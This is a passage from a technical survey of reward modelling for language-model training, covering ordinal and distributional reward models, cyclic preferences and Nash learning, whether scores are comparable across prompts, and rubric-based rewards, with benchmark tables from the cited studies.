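The paper's remedy is to label each training response as good, normal or bad. Bad responses should be rated 1 to 3, normal ones 4 to 6 and good ones 7 to 9. In the simplest version, a pair labelled good and bad counts as a success only if the good response is rated 7 to 9 and the bad one 1 to 3. A good response rated 7 then counts as much as one rated 9, so training doesn't push the two ratings further apart. The final version, called Region Flooding Tuning, widens the set of successful rating pairs into a triangle, which again pushes the ratings towards 9 and 1. Training can mix labelled pairs with ordinary comparisons.

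The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models of four sizes on 130,000 comparisons. The table shows each model's score without and with anchoring. PPE Preference tests choices between two responses, PPE Correctness tests whether a model can pick a correct answer from 32 candidates, and RMB covers helpfulness and harmlessness.

| Model size | RewardBench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
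| 7B | 87.8 → 86.2 | 61.1 → 62.3 | 61.3 → 62.4 | 71.5 → 70.1 |
| 14B | 89.3 → 87.3 | 63.0 → 63.4 | 64.3 → 65.6 | 73.8 → 72.8 |
| 32B | 91.3 → 88.9 | 63.9 → 64.6 | 66.1 → 67.3 | 75.6 → 74.8 |
| 72B | 89.3 → 89.1 | 65.1 → 65.3 | 64.3 → 66.4 | 73.5 → 74.2 |

Anchoring raised both PPE scores at every size, but lowered RewardBench at every size and RMB at every size except the largest. The researchers attribute the drops to noisy labels. GPT-4o supplied the quality levels, and people corrected them systematically only where answers could be checked, as in mathematics and coding. A second experiment, in which six human experts labelled role-play dialogues, supports this explanation. Anchoring raised a 7-billion-parameter model's overall score from 64.3 to 65.4, and from 68.1 to 70.2 when the training data also included unlabelled general comparisons. But the test partly measured whether the top-scored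 response was "good" and the bottom one "bad", which favours a model trained on those labels.

The unanchored 32B model averaged 74.2 over the four benchmarks, compared with 71.3 for GPT-4o and 68.6 for DeepSeek's 27B Bradley–Terry model. Most of its lead over the DeepSeek model comes from RMB, where the DeepSeek model scored only 57.9. On PPE Preference, the DeepSeek model scored 68.3, higher than any version of the ordinal model. Because these models also differ in their base models and training data, a fairer test trained the same 32B model with the Bradley–Terry loss, which lowered every benchmark score by 1.1 to 2.1 points.

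Anchoring had a clearer effect on the level of the ratings. Experts picked 100 good and 100 bad responses. The unanchored 32B model mostly rated the good ones above 5 and the bad ones below 5, perhaps because its instructions explained what each range meant. The anchored model rated the good ones 7–9 and the bad ones 1–3.

The model converts the distribution into an average rating, so none of the benchmark results use the distribution's shape. Using the most likely rating instead of the average produced many ties and reduced performance by 8.7% to 17.5%. The paper suggests subtracting a penalty for uncertainty from the average, but leaves this to future work. The results therefore show that training a model to predict a distribution can improve its single score, but they don't show that the distribution itself is useful.

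### What an average hides

A two-peaked distribution can show that readers fall into groups with opposite views of a response, which a middling average hides.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study the effects of "hidden context", which is anything that affects the labels but is missing from the reward model's input, such as which group a label came from. In their example, a college-admissions chatbot learns from its customers' choices whether to mention the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students. Suppose 80% of customers are well off and gain 1 unit from hearing about something else, while the other 20% gain 20 units from hearing about the grant. Mentioning the grant is worth 4 units on average and leaving it out is worth 0.8, but comparisons favour leaving it out by four to one.

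They prove that Bradley–Terry training on comparisons with hidden context ranks responses by their average chance of beating the others, provided every pair is equally likely to appear. This is the Borda count, a well-known voting rule. They also prove that no algorithm can always recover the order of average utilities from such comparisons, even with unlimited data.

A distribution learned from comparisons has the same limit. If 60% of people prefer A to B, everyone may find A fair while B delights 40% and disappoints the rest. Or everyone may find B fair while A delights 60% and disappoints the rest. The comparison fits both cases equally well, and only comparisons with other responses can help distinguish them. Treating ratings as independent causes another error. Suppose strict readers rate two responses 2 and 1, and an equal number of lenient readers rate them 3 and 2. Everyone prefers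 the first response, but if the two ratings are drawn independently, it scores higher only 75% of the time. A model that assumes independence can fit the unanimous comparisons only by misrepresenting how the ratings vary.

Siththaranjan and colleagues had already trained a model with the same double sum in 2023, except that a tie counted as half a win. They also trained one that outputs a mean and a variance. Their data came from Anthropic's HH-RLHF, where some annotators had chosen the more helpful response and others the more harmless one, and the reward models were trained without labels for which criterion applied. Both distributional models detected the mixture. In the model with separate probabilities, the responses explained 41% of the variation in scores on the combined data, compared with 63% on the helpfulness data and 53% on the harmlessness data alone.

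The researchers then tested the reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. They scored each response by either the mean of its reward distribution or the 1% quantile, the value that only 1% of the distribution falls below.

| Reward model, trained on both kinds of label | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry | 25.1% | 68.2% |
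| Mean and variance, scored by the mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, scored by the 1% quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Probabilities, scored by the mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Probabilities, scored by the 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

This is the strongest argument for keeping the distribution. When they used the mean as the score, both models did worse on jailbreaks than an ordinary reward model, and the improvement came entirely from using the low quantile instead. Using the low quantile penalises responses that have both favourable and unfavourable labels. That makes sense for safety, but it could suppress something a minority badly needs, like the grant information. The test covered only choices between two prepared responses, and the researchers did not train a chatbot with these rewards.

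### Training with the spread

*Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) uses a distribution in reinforcement learning. Its model needs ratings as well as comparisons. For each of ArmoRM's 19 attributes, it predicts 19 quantiles, from the 5% point to the 95% point. Quantile regression fits them by penalizing overestimates and underestimates differently. For the 5% point, the penalty per unit is 0.95 for predicting too high and 0.05 for predicting too low, so the best prediction has about 5% of the ratings below it. A gate like ArmoRM's then weights the attributes for each prompt.

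With its distribution reduced to the average, this model scored 91.2 on RewardBench, barely above ArmoRM's 90.8 (without the older test sets). For training, Dorka replaced the average with the expected value of $-e^{-\lambda r}$, which gives low scores more weight. With $\lambda = 2$, a guaranteed score of 0.5 is worth −0.37, while an even chance of 0 or 1 is worth −0.57. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way scored higher at the 5th to 25th percentiles than one trained on the average, and its average reward was similar. The experiment used the same reward model for training and evaluation, so it shows that training can take the spread of scores into account, but not that people would see fewer terrible answers.

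A bell curve has only one peak, and a fixed set of quantiles describes a distribution with several peaks only roughly. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, instead generate scores by starting from random noise and removing it in steps, as image generators do. Repeating this 32 times for one response gives a sample of its possible scores. They also found that 28% of responses in HelpSteer2 had human helpfulness ratings in separate clusters, and 24% had both low and high ratings, though with only a few ratings per response, gaps between them can appear by chance. The model's output tracks disagreement, but with many false alarms. It had several peaks for 63% of the responses with both low and high ratings, and also for 38% of those on which the annotators nearly agreed.

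Using the spread of the samples did little to improve selection, as subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from the average raised best-of-n accuracy by less than 0.4 points in every test. Leaving out the 30% most uncertain decisions raised accuracy by 4.6 to 7.3 points on RMB, but an ordinary reward model could also decline to judge responses with close scores. In reinforcement learning from the same starting model, rewards from the diffusion model led to an MT-Bench score of 74.8, compared with 71.5 for ArmoRM and 73.6 for the Bradley–Terry model on which both are built. Because the default reward is the average of the samples, this result is again stronger evidence for learning a distribution than for using its spread.

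*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses a reward model that outputs a mean and a variance. The paper reports gains in both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling on four datasets where preferences diverge.

### When no scores fit

A distribution still places each response on a single scale. Suppose people prefer A to B 70% of the time, B to C 70% of the time, and C to A 70% of the time. The scores would have to satisfy

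$$r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A),$$

which is impossible. Under the Bradley–Terry model each preference calls for a gap of 0.85, but the gaps around a loop must add up to zero. The best fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. Preferences like these are called intransitive.

Preferences can form a cycle even when nobody is confused. *REBEL* (2024) notes that cycles can come from combining groups of people, or from judging different pairs by different features. If a third of readers rank the responses A, B, C, a third B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) estimates that, with three responses, about 6% of all possible mixes of the six rankings produce a cycle. Under its assumptions, at least one cycle becomes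 almost certain as the number of responses grows. Real readers share many tastes, so random mixes are a poor guide to how often real preferences form cycles.

Most of the direct evidence comes from language models acting as judges. On long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) found cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. Coin flips among three answers would produce a cycle 25% of the time. *Back to Blackwell* (2026) found that cycles were frequent once a judge compared enough responses to a prompt, and that judging one criterion at a time reduced them but didn't eliminate them. It also notes that a cycle may involve only weak responses, while another response beats them all. Best-of-n can still find the winner in that case.

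Researchers disagree about what a cycle means. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) attributes cycles in models' choices to a mixture of several consistent orderings. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) treats cycles as a sign of bad labels and corrects or down-weights the comparisons involved. Ordinary preference datasets can't resolve this disagreement because they have only two responses per prompt, and a cycle requires at least three.

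### Scores for pairs

A reward model can represent cyclic preferences if it takes both responses as input and predicts which one people prefer. But comparing every pair among 64 responses takes 2,016 passes through the model, and swapping the order of the two responses can change the prediction.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid both problems with a general preference model. It reads each response once and represents it as a vector, so 64 responses take 64 passes. In two dimensions, the score for preferring $y_i$ to $y_j$ is

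$$s(y_i \succ y_j) = v_{i1}v_{j2} - v_{i2}v_{j1},$$

and the predicted probability is $\sigma(s)$. Swapping the responses reverses the sign. If the vectors for A, B and C point at 0, 120 and 240 degrees on a circle of radius 1, each beats the next with a score of 0.87, or a probability of 70%, which reproduces the cycle. If the second coordinate is always 1, the formula becomes $v_{i1} - v_{j1}$, the Bradley–Terry model. Larger versions add up several such pairs of coordinates, with weights that depend on the prompt.

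On cycles built from UltraFeedback's attribute ratings, the model was 100% accurate, while Bradley–Terry models scored between 50% and 63%. This confirms that the formula can represent such cycles, but doesn't show that they are common. On RewardBench, the score rose from 74.9 to 82.3 with a 2-billion-parameter base model and from 90.6 to 91.9 with an 8-billion-parameter one, using the best of four vector sizes. A single score can order RewardBench's pairs correctly, so cycles probably don't explain the gain.

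To train a language model, they average each response's scores against other responses sampled from the model. This average changes during training because the model's responses change. Suppose the model writes A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each. In the cycle above, C averages 0.61, A averages 0 and B averages −0.61, so training favours C. Once C is common, B has the highest average. A Bradley–Terry score also reflects an average over opponents, but those opponents come from the reward model's training data and don't change as the language model trains.

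The trained 8-billion-parameter Llama models had higher win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 than those trained with Bradley–Terry rewards, but they wrote longer answers. After the third and last round, their length-adjusted win rates were lower than those of the Bradley–Terry models in all four comparisons. In one comparison, their raw win rate was 48.3%, compared with 44.2% for the Bradley–Terry model, but their length-adjusted rate was 37.7%, compared with 42.2%.

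Giving up the single score can also reduce accuracy. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) analyses a simple case in which true scores exist for $K$ responses. A reward model learns about each response from every comparison that includes it, while an unrestricted pairwise model learns each pair separately. With the same number of labels, the bound on the largest error is about $\sqrt{K}$ times as large for the pairwise model, or four times as large for 16 responses. A language model in training could exploit those errors. The problem should be smaller for the general preference model, because its vectors also share information between pairs.

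### Training as a game

If preferences form a cycle, no single response is best. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, therefore change the goal of training. They first fit a preference model $P(y \succ y' \mid x)$ that reads both responses. They then look for a language model $\pi$ that does as well as possible against its toughest opponent:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

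The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a strategy that no opponent can beat more than half the time. In the 70% cycle, a model that always writes A loses 70% of its contests to one that always writes C. A model that writes each response a third of the time wins half its contests against any opponent. If one response beats all the others, the equilibrium is to always write that response.

Munos and colleagues argue that mixing responses respects differences between people. In their example, three groups of nearly equal size have preferences that form a cycle. Maximising a Bradley–Terry reward produces only one response, and a tiny change in the groups' sizes can change which one. The equilibrium keeps the probability of each response close to one third. Random mixing would suit a request for a story, but it doesn't give each reader the response they prefer.

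In practice, the language model and an opponent each answer a prompt. The reward is the preference model's probability that the language model's answer wins, minus one half and a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The best results came from an opponent that blended the current model with the starting one. Averaging over the opponent's answers turns the pairwise function back into one number per response, which changes as the opponent changes. This number doesn't measure how much better a response is. Each reward also requires a second response and a pass through a model that reads both.

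On a summarisation task judged by the language model PaLM 2, the best version beat a model trained by ordinary RLHF in 59.8% of contests. The version trained only against the current model won 48.9%, and the one trained only against the starting model won 14.8%, so the choice of opponent mattered greatly. Munos and colleagues warn that this isn't a fair comparison with RLHF, since the preference model and the reward model may differ in quality. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) later identified a possible instability in training against the current model and proposed a more stable algorithm.

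## Are scores comparable from one prompt to another

A developer who filters a training set has to decide whether a response that scores 3 on one prompt is better than a response that scores 2 on another. Training on comparisons doesn't guarantee that scores are comparable across prompts, because adding a constant to every score for one prompt leaves the comparisons unchanged. The usual benchmarks don't test this, since they only compare responses to the same prompt. Direct measurements show that existing reward models contain useful information about how good the responses to a prompt are overall, even when they were trained only on comparisons. But their scores also differ between prompts in ways that human ratings don't.

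### Keeping the best 30% of a pool

The main test of pooled selection in *Poolwise* uses 378 HelpSteer prompts with four responses each. One annotator rated each response from 0 to 4 for helpfulness. A reward model scores all 1,512 responses, and the researchers average the human ratings of the 454 (30%) with the highest scores. Choosing 454 responses at random gives an average of 2.83, while choosing them by human rating gives 3.73, the highest possible.

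About 26% of the variance in these ratings is between prompts, because some prompts received mostly good responses and others mostly bad ones. Selecting good responses therefore means taking more from some prompts than from others.

### Correct, permuted and omitted averages

The regression loss combines the error in the score gaps between a prompt's responses with the error in their average score. To test whether learning the average improves selection, the researchers trained three versions of each model. The first used the full loss with the correct averages, and the second left out the error in the average. The third kept that error but shuffled the average ratings among the prompts, so a prompt whose responses averaged 3.5 might get a target of 1.75. The shuffled version controls for the possibility that the extra loss term helps even when its targets are wrong.

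The researchers used Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. In the first experiment, they trained the models on 5,239 HelpSteer prompts with four responses each and tested them on 1,123 other prompts. In the second, they trained them on 6,667 HelpSteer2 pairs and tested them on the pool of 378 prompts. The table gives averages over five runs at 1.7 billion parameters. Accuracy is pairwise, comparing only responses to the same prompt.

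| Training | Groups of four: rating of selection | Accuracy | Pairs: rating of selection | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct averages | 3.345 | 75.3% | 3.222 | 68.1% |
| Permuted averages | 3.234 | 74.7% | 3.144 | 66.4% |
| Omitted averages | 3.226 | 76.1% | 3.162 | 65.0% |
| Bradley–Terry | not tested | not tested | 3.042 | 66.8% |
| Random selection | 2.850 | | 2.827 | |

In the first experiment, the model with correct averages selected responses rated 0.118 points higher than those selected by the model without averages (95% interval 0.072 to 0.160). It did better in all five runs, and the gap was similar for the smaller models, at 0.095 points. The model without averages selected responses rated 0.376 points higher than random selection did, so adding the correct averages increased the benefit of selection by almost a third. Permuted averages did not produce this gain, which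 shows that it came from the information in the averages.

The model without averages was nevertheless slightly better at ordering responses to the same prompt, so a developer who chose between the two models by pairwise accuracy would pick the one that is worse at filtering data.

The second experiment produced the 0.180-point lead over Bradley–Terry training mentioned earlier. Better ordering within prompts can't explain much of that lead, because when the same two models picked the best of four responses to each prompt, their choices differed by only 0.016 points, well within the margin of error.

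But supervision of the level accounts for only a third of the 0.180-point difference. Like the Bradley–Terry model, the model without averages had no information about level, yet it did better by 0.120 points. Those two models differ in their training settings as well as their losses, so the cause is uncertain. It may be that squared error ties the gaps between scores to the gaps between ratings, while the Bradley–Terry loss lets the score gaps grow. On HelpSteer, 71% of the variance in the Bradley–Terry model's scores lay between prompts, compared with 60% for the model without averages, 45% for the model with correct averages and 26% for the human ratings.

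### Why removing each prompt's average makes selection worse

If the offsets in a trained reward model were arbitrary, removing them should improve pooled selection. The researchers tried this on six published reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each HelpSteer prompt, they generated twelve extra responses with two small language models, averaged the reward model's scores for these, and centered the scores of the four rated responses by subtracting that average.

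| Reward model | Learned from | Rating of selection | Change after centering | Share of selection replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Comparisons | 3.27 | −0.33 | 50% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Comparisons | 3.24 | −0.26 | 50% |
| Tulu-3-8B-RM | Comparisons | 3.20 | −0.15 | 38% |
| ArmoRM | Ratings | 3.33 | −0.13 | 28% |
| URM | Ratings | 3.28 | −0.15 | 31% |
| DPA | Ratings | 3.31 | −0.07 | 23% |

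Centering made every model's selection worse, whether the researchers kept 10% of the responses or 70%. On average, the decline was about twice as large for models trained on comparisons as for those trained on ratings. The first Skywork model lost about three quarters of its advantage over random selection. So although the Bradley–Terry loss does not require the right score level for each prompt, these models had learned a good deal about it.

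Centering hurts because a prompt's average score reflects both any arbitrary offset and how well language models handle that prompt. Suppose all the answers to an easy question are good and a reward model gives each about 5. On a hard question, it gives three bad answers 0 and a mediocre one 1. If the extra responses average 5 on the easy question and 0 on the hard one, centering lowers the good answers' scores to about 0 and leaves the mediocre answer at 1, so the mediocre answer is selected first. The real data follow this pattern. The responses that centering added to the selection had average ratings of 2.65 to 2.92, compared with 3.15 to 3.31 for those it removed.

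The amount lost also depends on which language models write the extra responses, and no choice of models isolates the arbitrary part of the offset. The experiment therefore shows that the level contains more useful information than noise for this purpose, but not that the level is accurate.

Most of the remaining error in pooled selection comes from the overall level of each prompt's scores. The researchers kept each model's order within every prompt and used the human ratings to choose how many responses to take from each prompt. This would raise the selection's rating by 0.36 to 0.48 points, and correcting the order as well would add only about 0.04 to 0.06 more. These figures overstate what a better reward model could achieve because they rely on single ratings, which are noisy, but the gap between the two gains is large.

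Centering also hurt on IFEval, where a program checks whether responses follow explicit instructions, so lenient or strict raters can't explain the loss. The share of selected responses that passed fell by 6 to 11 percentage points for all six models. For about half of the 541 prompts, all six responses passed or all six failed, so the choice of prompt mattered a lot. The losses were smaller on news summaries, and ArmoRM had none. Two language models that rated responses directly, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, lost 0.10 and 0.22 points on HelpSteer.

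### Removing or replacing the prompt

One explanation for the usefulness of score levels is that a reward model learns from comparisons what a failed answer looks like. If it has learned that evasive answers lose, it can give them low scores on every prompt, including one where all four responses are evasive. This requires the model to judge whether a response fits its prompt, which researchers can test by scoring the same response with a different prompt.

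In *Poolwise*, moving HelpSteer2 responses to unrelated prompts lowered the six models' scores by 1.1 to 3.7 standard deviations. Between 88% and 99% of responses scored higher with their own prompt than with any of four others. Rewording the prompt changed scores by only about 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, so the models respond more to what a prompt asks than to how it is phrased.

The researchers also replaced every HelpSteer prompt with one fixed instruction, such as "Please respond." With the real prompts, a prompt's average score correlated with its average human rating at 0.40 to 0.58. With the fixed instruction, the correlation fell to between −0.03 and 0.15. Responses to the same original prompt still received similar scores, presumably because they share a topic and style. These similarities were almost unrelated to quality, so the useful information in a prompt's average score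 comes from the model reading the prompt and response together.

These correlations are somewhat inflated because both averages come from the same four responses. When the researchers compared a reward model's average score on half of each prompt's responses with human ratings of the other half, the correlation was 0.22 to 0.31. Human ratings of the two halves had a correlation of only 0.38, so the models captured much of what was predictable.

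Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) got a different result for mathematics in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*. They tested reward models that estimate how likely a solution is to be correct, and found that removing the question changed the ranking of solutions less than removing half the steps did. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers on four mathematics tests when the reward model picked one solution from several.

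| Input to the reward model | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, best of 16 | Llama-3.2-1B, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 64.4 | 24.8 |
| Question and solution | 66.5 | 35.2 |
| Solution only | 66.1 | 32.2 |
| Solution with another question | 65.4 | 24.0 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that these models assess whether a solution is consistent and depend little on understanding the problem. The Qwen results are weak support, because selection gained only 2.1 points. With the Llama model, removing the question noticeably reduced the gain, from 10.4 points to 7.4. Supplying the wrong question removed the whole gain, so the reward model does use a question when it has one. A worked solution also tends to repeat the numbers in the problem, which would let the reward model reconstruct much of the missing question.

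The finding doesn't carry over to general conversation. In the *Poolwise* tests with real prompts, a response that people rated one standard deviation above another response to the same prompt scored 0.34 to 0.54 standard deviations higher. When the fixed instruction replaced the real prompt, the difference ranged from 0.19 lower to 0.21 higher. Without the real prompt, these reward models could barely rank the responses, let alone measure how good each one was.

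### Differences that human ratings do not show

On HelpSteer2, differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variance in the six models' scores, but about 0% of the variance in human ratings. Most of the reward models tested also gave lower scores to responses to longer prompts, although people found those responses about as helpful as responses to shorter prompts.

Some of the error may be in the human ratings. HelpSteer2's annotators saw both responses to a prompt, and their two helpfulness ratings have a slightly negative correlation (−0.08). This could happen if they partly graded the responses against each other, which would hide real differences between prompts. HelpSteer's annotators rated each response independently, but the two datasets also differ in their responses and annotators, so comparing them can't show how much of the models' variation is error.

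A fixed score threshold also gave mixed results. The researchers chose the threshold that kept 30% of responses to one half of the HelpSteer prompts. It kept 26% to 35% of responses to the other half, but 46% to 60% of HelpSteer2 responses for five of the six models. The HelpSteer2 responses that passed still had average ratings of about 3.2 to 3.4, so the threshold worked better for maintaining quality than for controlling how much data to keep.

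As a simple repair, the researchers used half of the prompts to fit formulas that gave separate weights to a prompt's average score and to a response's difference from that average. On the other half, the best formula improved selection by 0.024 points, which could be chance. *Poolwise* also cites work by Hasanaliyev and colleagues, who predict a prompt's average reward from a numerical representation of its text to route prompts to suitable language models. A similar prediction explained 7% to 31% of the variation in average scores for the six models, so most of that variation isn't a simple function of the prompt's text.

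A reward model can also agree well with people across prompts but order the responses to a single prompt poorly. Landesberg, cited in *Poolwise*, separates a judge's agreement with people into these two parts and studies cases where best-of-n choices go wrong despite good overall scores. A developer who uses a reward model both to compare scores across prompts and to choose among responses to one prompt therefore needs to measure both kinds of agreement.

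### Labels from real conversations

Chatbot users often judge single responses, which gives developers labels that don't depend on a second response to the same prompt. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on such judgements. They took conversations from WildChat, a public collection, and had the language model gpt-oss-120b infer each user's satisfaction with a response from the user's next message.

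The labels were explicit rejection, correction of an error, neutral, positive engagement and explicit satisfaction. In an initial sample of 10,000 messages, 82% expressed no opinion, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. Peng and colleagues recovered about 12,000 more positive examples from neutral messages that closely resembled nearby messages with positive feedback. They corrected 572 cases in which a user had complained about a justified refusal, and discarded the remaining neutral cases. This left about 186,000 labelled responses.

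Small labelling errors could affect a whole class of prompts. Without the 572 corrections, the 4-billion-parameter model learned to penalise refusals in general. Its accuracy at ranking a refusal above a harmful answer fell from 90.4% to 28.5%, while its accuracy at ranking a helpful answer above a needless refusal rose from 72.0% to 97.0%.

The four remaining labels have an order but no obvious spacing, so the researchers used ordinal regression. The model learns three yes-or-no probabilities, namely that the label is above 1, above 2 and above 3. The reward is

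$$r(x,y) = 1 + \sum_{k=1}^{3} P(\text{label} > k \mid x, y).$$

If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, the reward is 2.8. Unlike comparisons, these labels constrain the level of a prompt's scores.

Peng and colleagues tested comparability on 948 responses from other WildChat conversations, each with positive or negative feedback. They measured how often a response with positive feedback scored higher than one with negative feedback, including pairs from different prompts. WildReward did significantly better than several reward models trained on comparisons.

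That test favoured WildReward because the same method labelled both its training data and the test. The other models also had different training data, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of ordinal regression. *Poolwise* independently tested WildReward on HelpSteer, which uses a different kind of human label, and its advantage in comparing responses across prompts did not show up. The 8-billion-parameter WildReward model selected responses with an average rating of 3.24, within the range of the six other reward models (3.20 to 3.33).

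Peng and colleagues found that, with the same amount of data, training on feedback from ten times as many users gave better models, perhaps because differences in how readily users complain then matter less. When a user's message was unclear, the labelling instructions allowed gpt-oss-120b to judge the response directly, so some labels reflect the language model's judgment instead of the user's.

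### Corrections for each prompt and each language model

Some researchers remove differences in level between prompts deliberately. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, replace a response's score with its win rate against responses that a reference model writes to the same prompt:

$$C(x,y) = P\big(r(x,y) > r(x,z)\big) + \tfrac12 P\big(r(x,y) = r(x,z)\big), \qquad z \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x).$$

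The calibrated reward of a response is the fraction of the reference model's responses to the same prompt that it outscores. A response that scores higher than nine out of ten reference responses gets 0.9, whether its raw score is 2 or 200. If there are no ties, the calibrated rewards of the reference model's responses are spread evenly from 0 to 1 on every prompt. Reward collapse also gives every prompt the same reward distribution, but here that is intended.

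Calibration suits Balashankar and colleagues' goal of training a language model that beats the reference model as often as possible. They prove that the calibrated reward is the right one for maximising this win rate under a KL penalty. They also report that calibration reduces exploitation of the reward model and improves win rates on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. It would probably harm pooled selection, though, because the best of ten terrible answers would score as high as the best of ten excellent ones.

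In *CHARM*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) correct a different offset, which depends on which language model wrote the response. They found that several reward models score responses from certain language models too highly, especially models already trained on preferences. They measure this against Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from anonymous models. The difference between two models' ratings gives the expected win rate, which is 64% for a model with a 100-point lead.

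Suppose the ratings imply that model A should beat model B 45% of the time, but a reward model's scores imply 75%. Zhu and colleagues add a constant to all of A's scores so that the average predicted win rate becomes 45%. The constant would be −1.3 if A's score differed from B's by the same amount in every pair. They then relabel the pairs using the adjusted scores and train the reward model on the new labels. The constant changes only one score in each pair, so it can change the order of responses within a prompt, unlike an offset added to every response to that prompt.

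The method raised one Skywork reward model's accuracy on the RM-Bench benchmark from 69.9% to 71.5%, while training on the same pairs without the adjustment gave 70.0%. The bias also varied with the kind of prompt. On a measure where 0 means the predicted win rate matches the Elo ratings, the mismatch was 0.32 for mathematics and reasoning and 0.89 for factual questions. In a further experiment, a separate constant for each of six categories raised accuracy to 72.3%, compared with 71.4% for a single constant. Some of the variation in mismatch may reflect real differences in what the two language models do well, unless the expected win rates were also specific to each category.

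### Whether better comparability improves a trained model

Two of these projects also trained language models. Peng and colleagues used WildReward to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO, which raised its Arena-Hard score from 55.7 to 63.5, compared with 57.7 using ArmoRM. Zhu and colleagues got better instruction-following from their corrected reward model than from the original. In both cases the reward model only chose between responses to the same prompt, where offsets make no difference, so the gains show that these reward models order responses well but not that scores comparable across prompts help.

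*Poolwise* tested this directly by filtering a training pool with raw and with centered scores. The two selections shared a little under half of their examples. DPO on either selection produced models that beat the original 1.7-billion-parameter model in only 50% to 51% of comparisons. Because training had so little effect, the experiment could hardly have detected a difference between the two selections.

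## Grading each prompt by its own criteria

Scores on different prompts are comparable only if something defines what each score requires on each prompt. A rubric does this explicitly by listing what a good response to a particular prompt should contain or avoid. A judge model checks each response against the list, so the score depends on the criteria the response meets, not on the other responses to the prompt. The rubric therefore determines the level and spread of a prompt's rewards. Flaws in the rubric or the judge make the reward less accurate, and a language model can exploit them during training.

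### From criteria to a score

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, describe a method with three steps.

1. A strong language model reads the prompt and a reference answer, then writes 7 to 20 criteria. It labels each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. A person can also write the criteria.
2. A judge model reads the response and decides whether it meets each criterion.
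3. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise. The weights $w_j$ were 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall.

The question about New Zealand's capital needs only one criterion, that the answer names Wellington. Each answer that does scores 1 and any other scores 0, whether seven of eight answers are correct or only one is. As Gunjal and colleagues point out, an automatically checkable reward is a rubric with a single criterion.

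A request for a short story about a best friend needs more criteria. The table applies a made-up rubric to four stories.

| Criterion | Weight | Story A | Story B | Story C | Story D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centres on a friendship | 1.0 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Shows the friend's character through a specific detail | 0.7 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Something changes between the beginning and the end | 0.7 | yes | no | no | no |
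| Ends without stating a moral | 0.3 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| **Reward** | | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

The scores spread out because the stories differ on the criteria. Eight nearly identical drafts would get about the same reward, whereas a prompt-aware utility would still spread them out. A rubric is also more flexible than ArmoRM's gate, which reweights 19 fixed attributes but cannot add a new one.

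The example also shows two weaknesses. Stories C and D tie, although D isn't about a friendship, because D makes up for failing the essential criterion by meeting two lesser ones. The 16 possible combinations of verdicts on the four criteria also produce only 10 different rewards.

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, object that fixed points don't reflect how well a criterion separates the responses a model currently writes. They borrow a statistical model from educational testing that uses the pattern of verdicts to estimate a single underlying quality. A criterion that good and bad responses meet equally often then counts for little. They report that their method needs fewer judge requests and is competitive with ordinary training. However, it assumes that every criterion measures the same quality, which seems doubtful for a rubric that covers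 both a story's subject and its style.

Dividing by the total weight puts every prompt's rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. Gunjal and colleagues say this makes rewards comparable across prompts, but some rubrics can still be stricter than others. If one rubric requires three obvious facts and another requires twelve obscure ones, equally good responses will get different scores. This did not matter much in their experiments because they trained with GRPO, which subtracts the mean of each prompt's rewards and divides by their standard deviation. It would matter if responses to different prompts were pooled and then selected by reward.

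### Finding criteria in failed responses

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) bases each prompt's criteria on the ways a response could fail. Small language models first write responses of varying quality to the prompt. A 72-billion-parameter model then lists the possible failures, turns them into yes-or-no questions, and gives each question a weight from 0 to 100. In a manual check of 50 instructions, this method produced the better checklist 56% of the time, compared with 38% for writing the checklist from the instruction alone.

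The judge gives each answer a score from 0 to 100 instead of a yes or no. The researchers average 25 of these scores, which also makes ties less likely. If a program can check the item, such as whether a text contains a certain word, they average the program's result with the judge's score.

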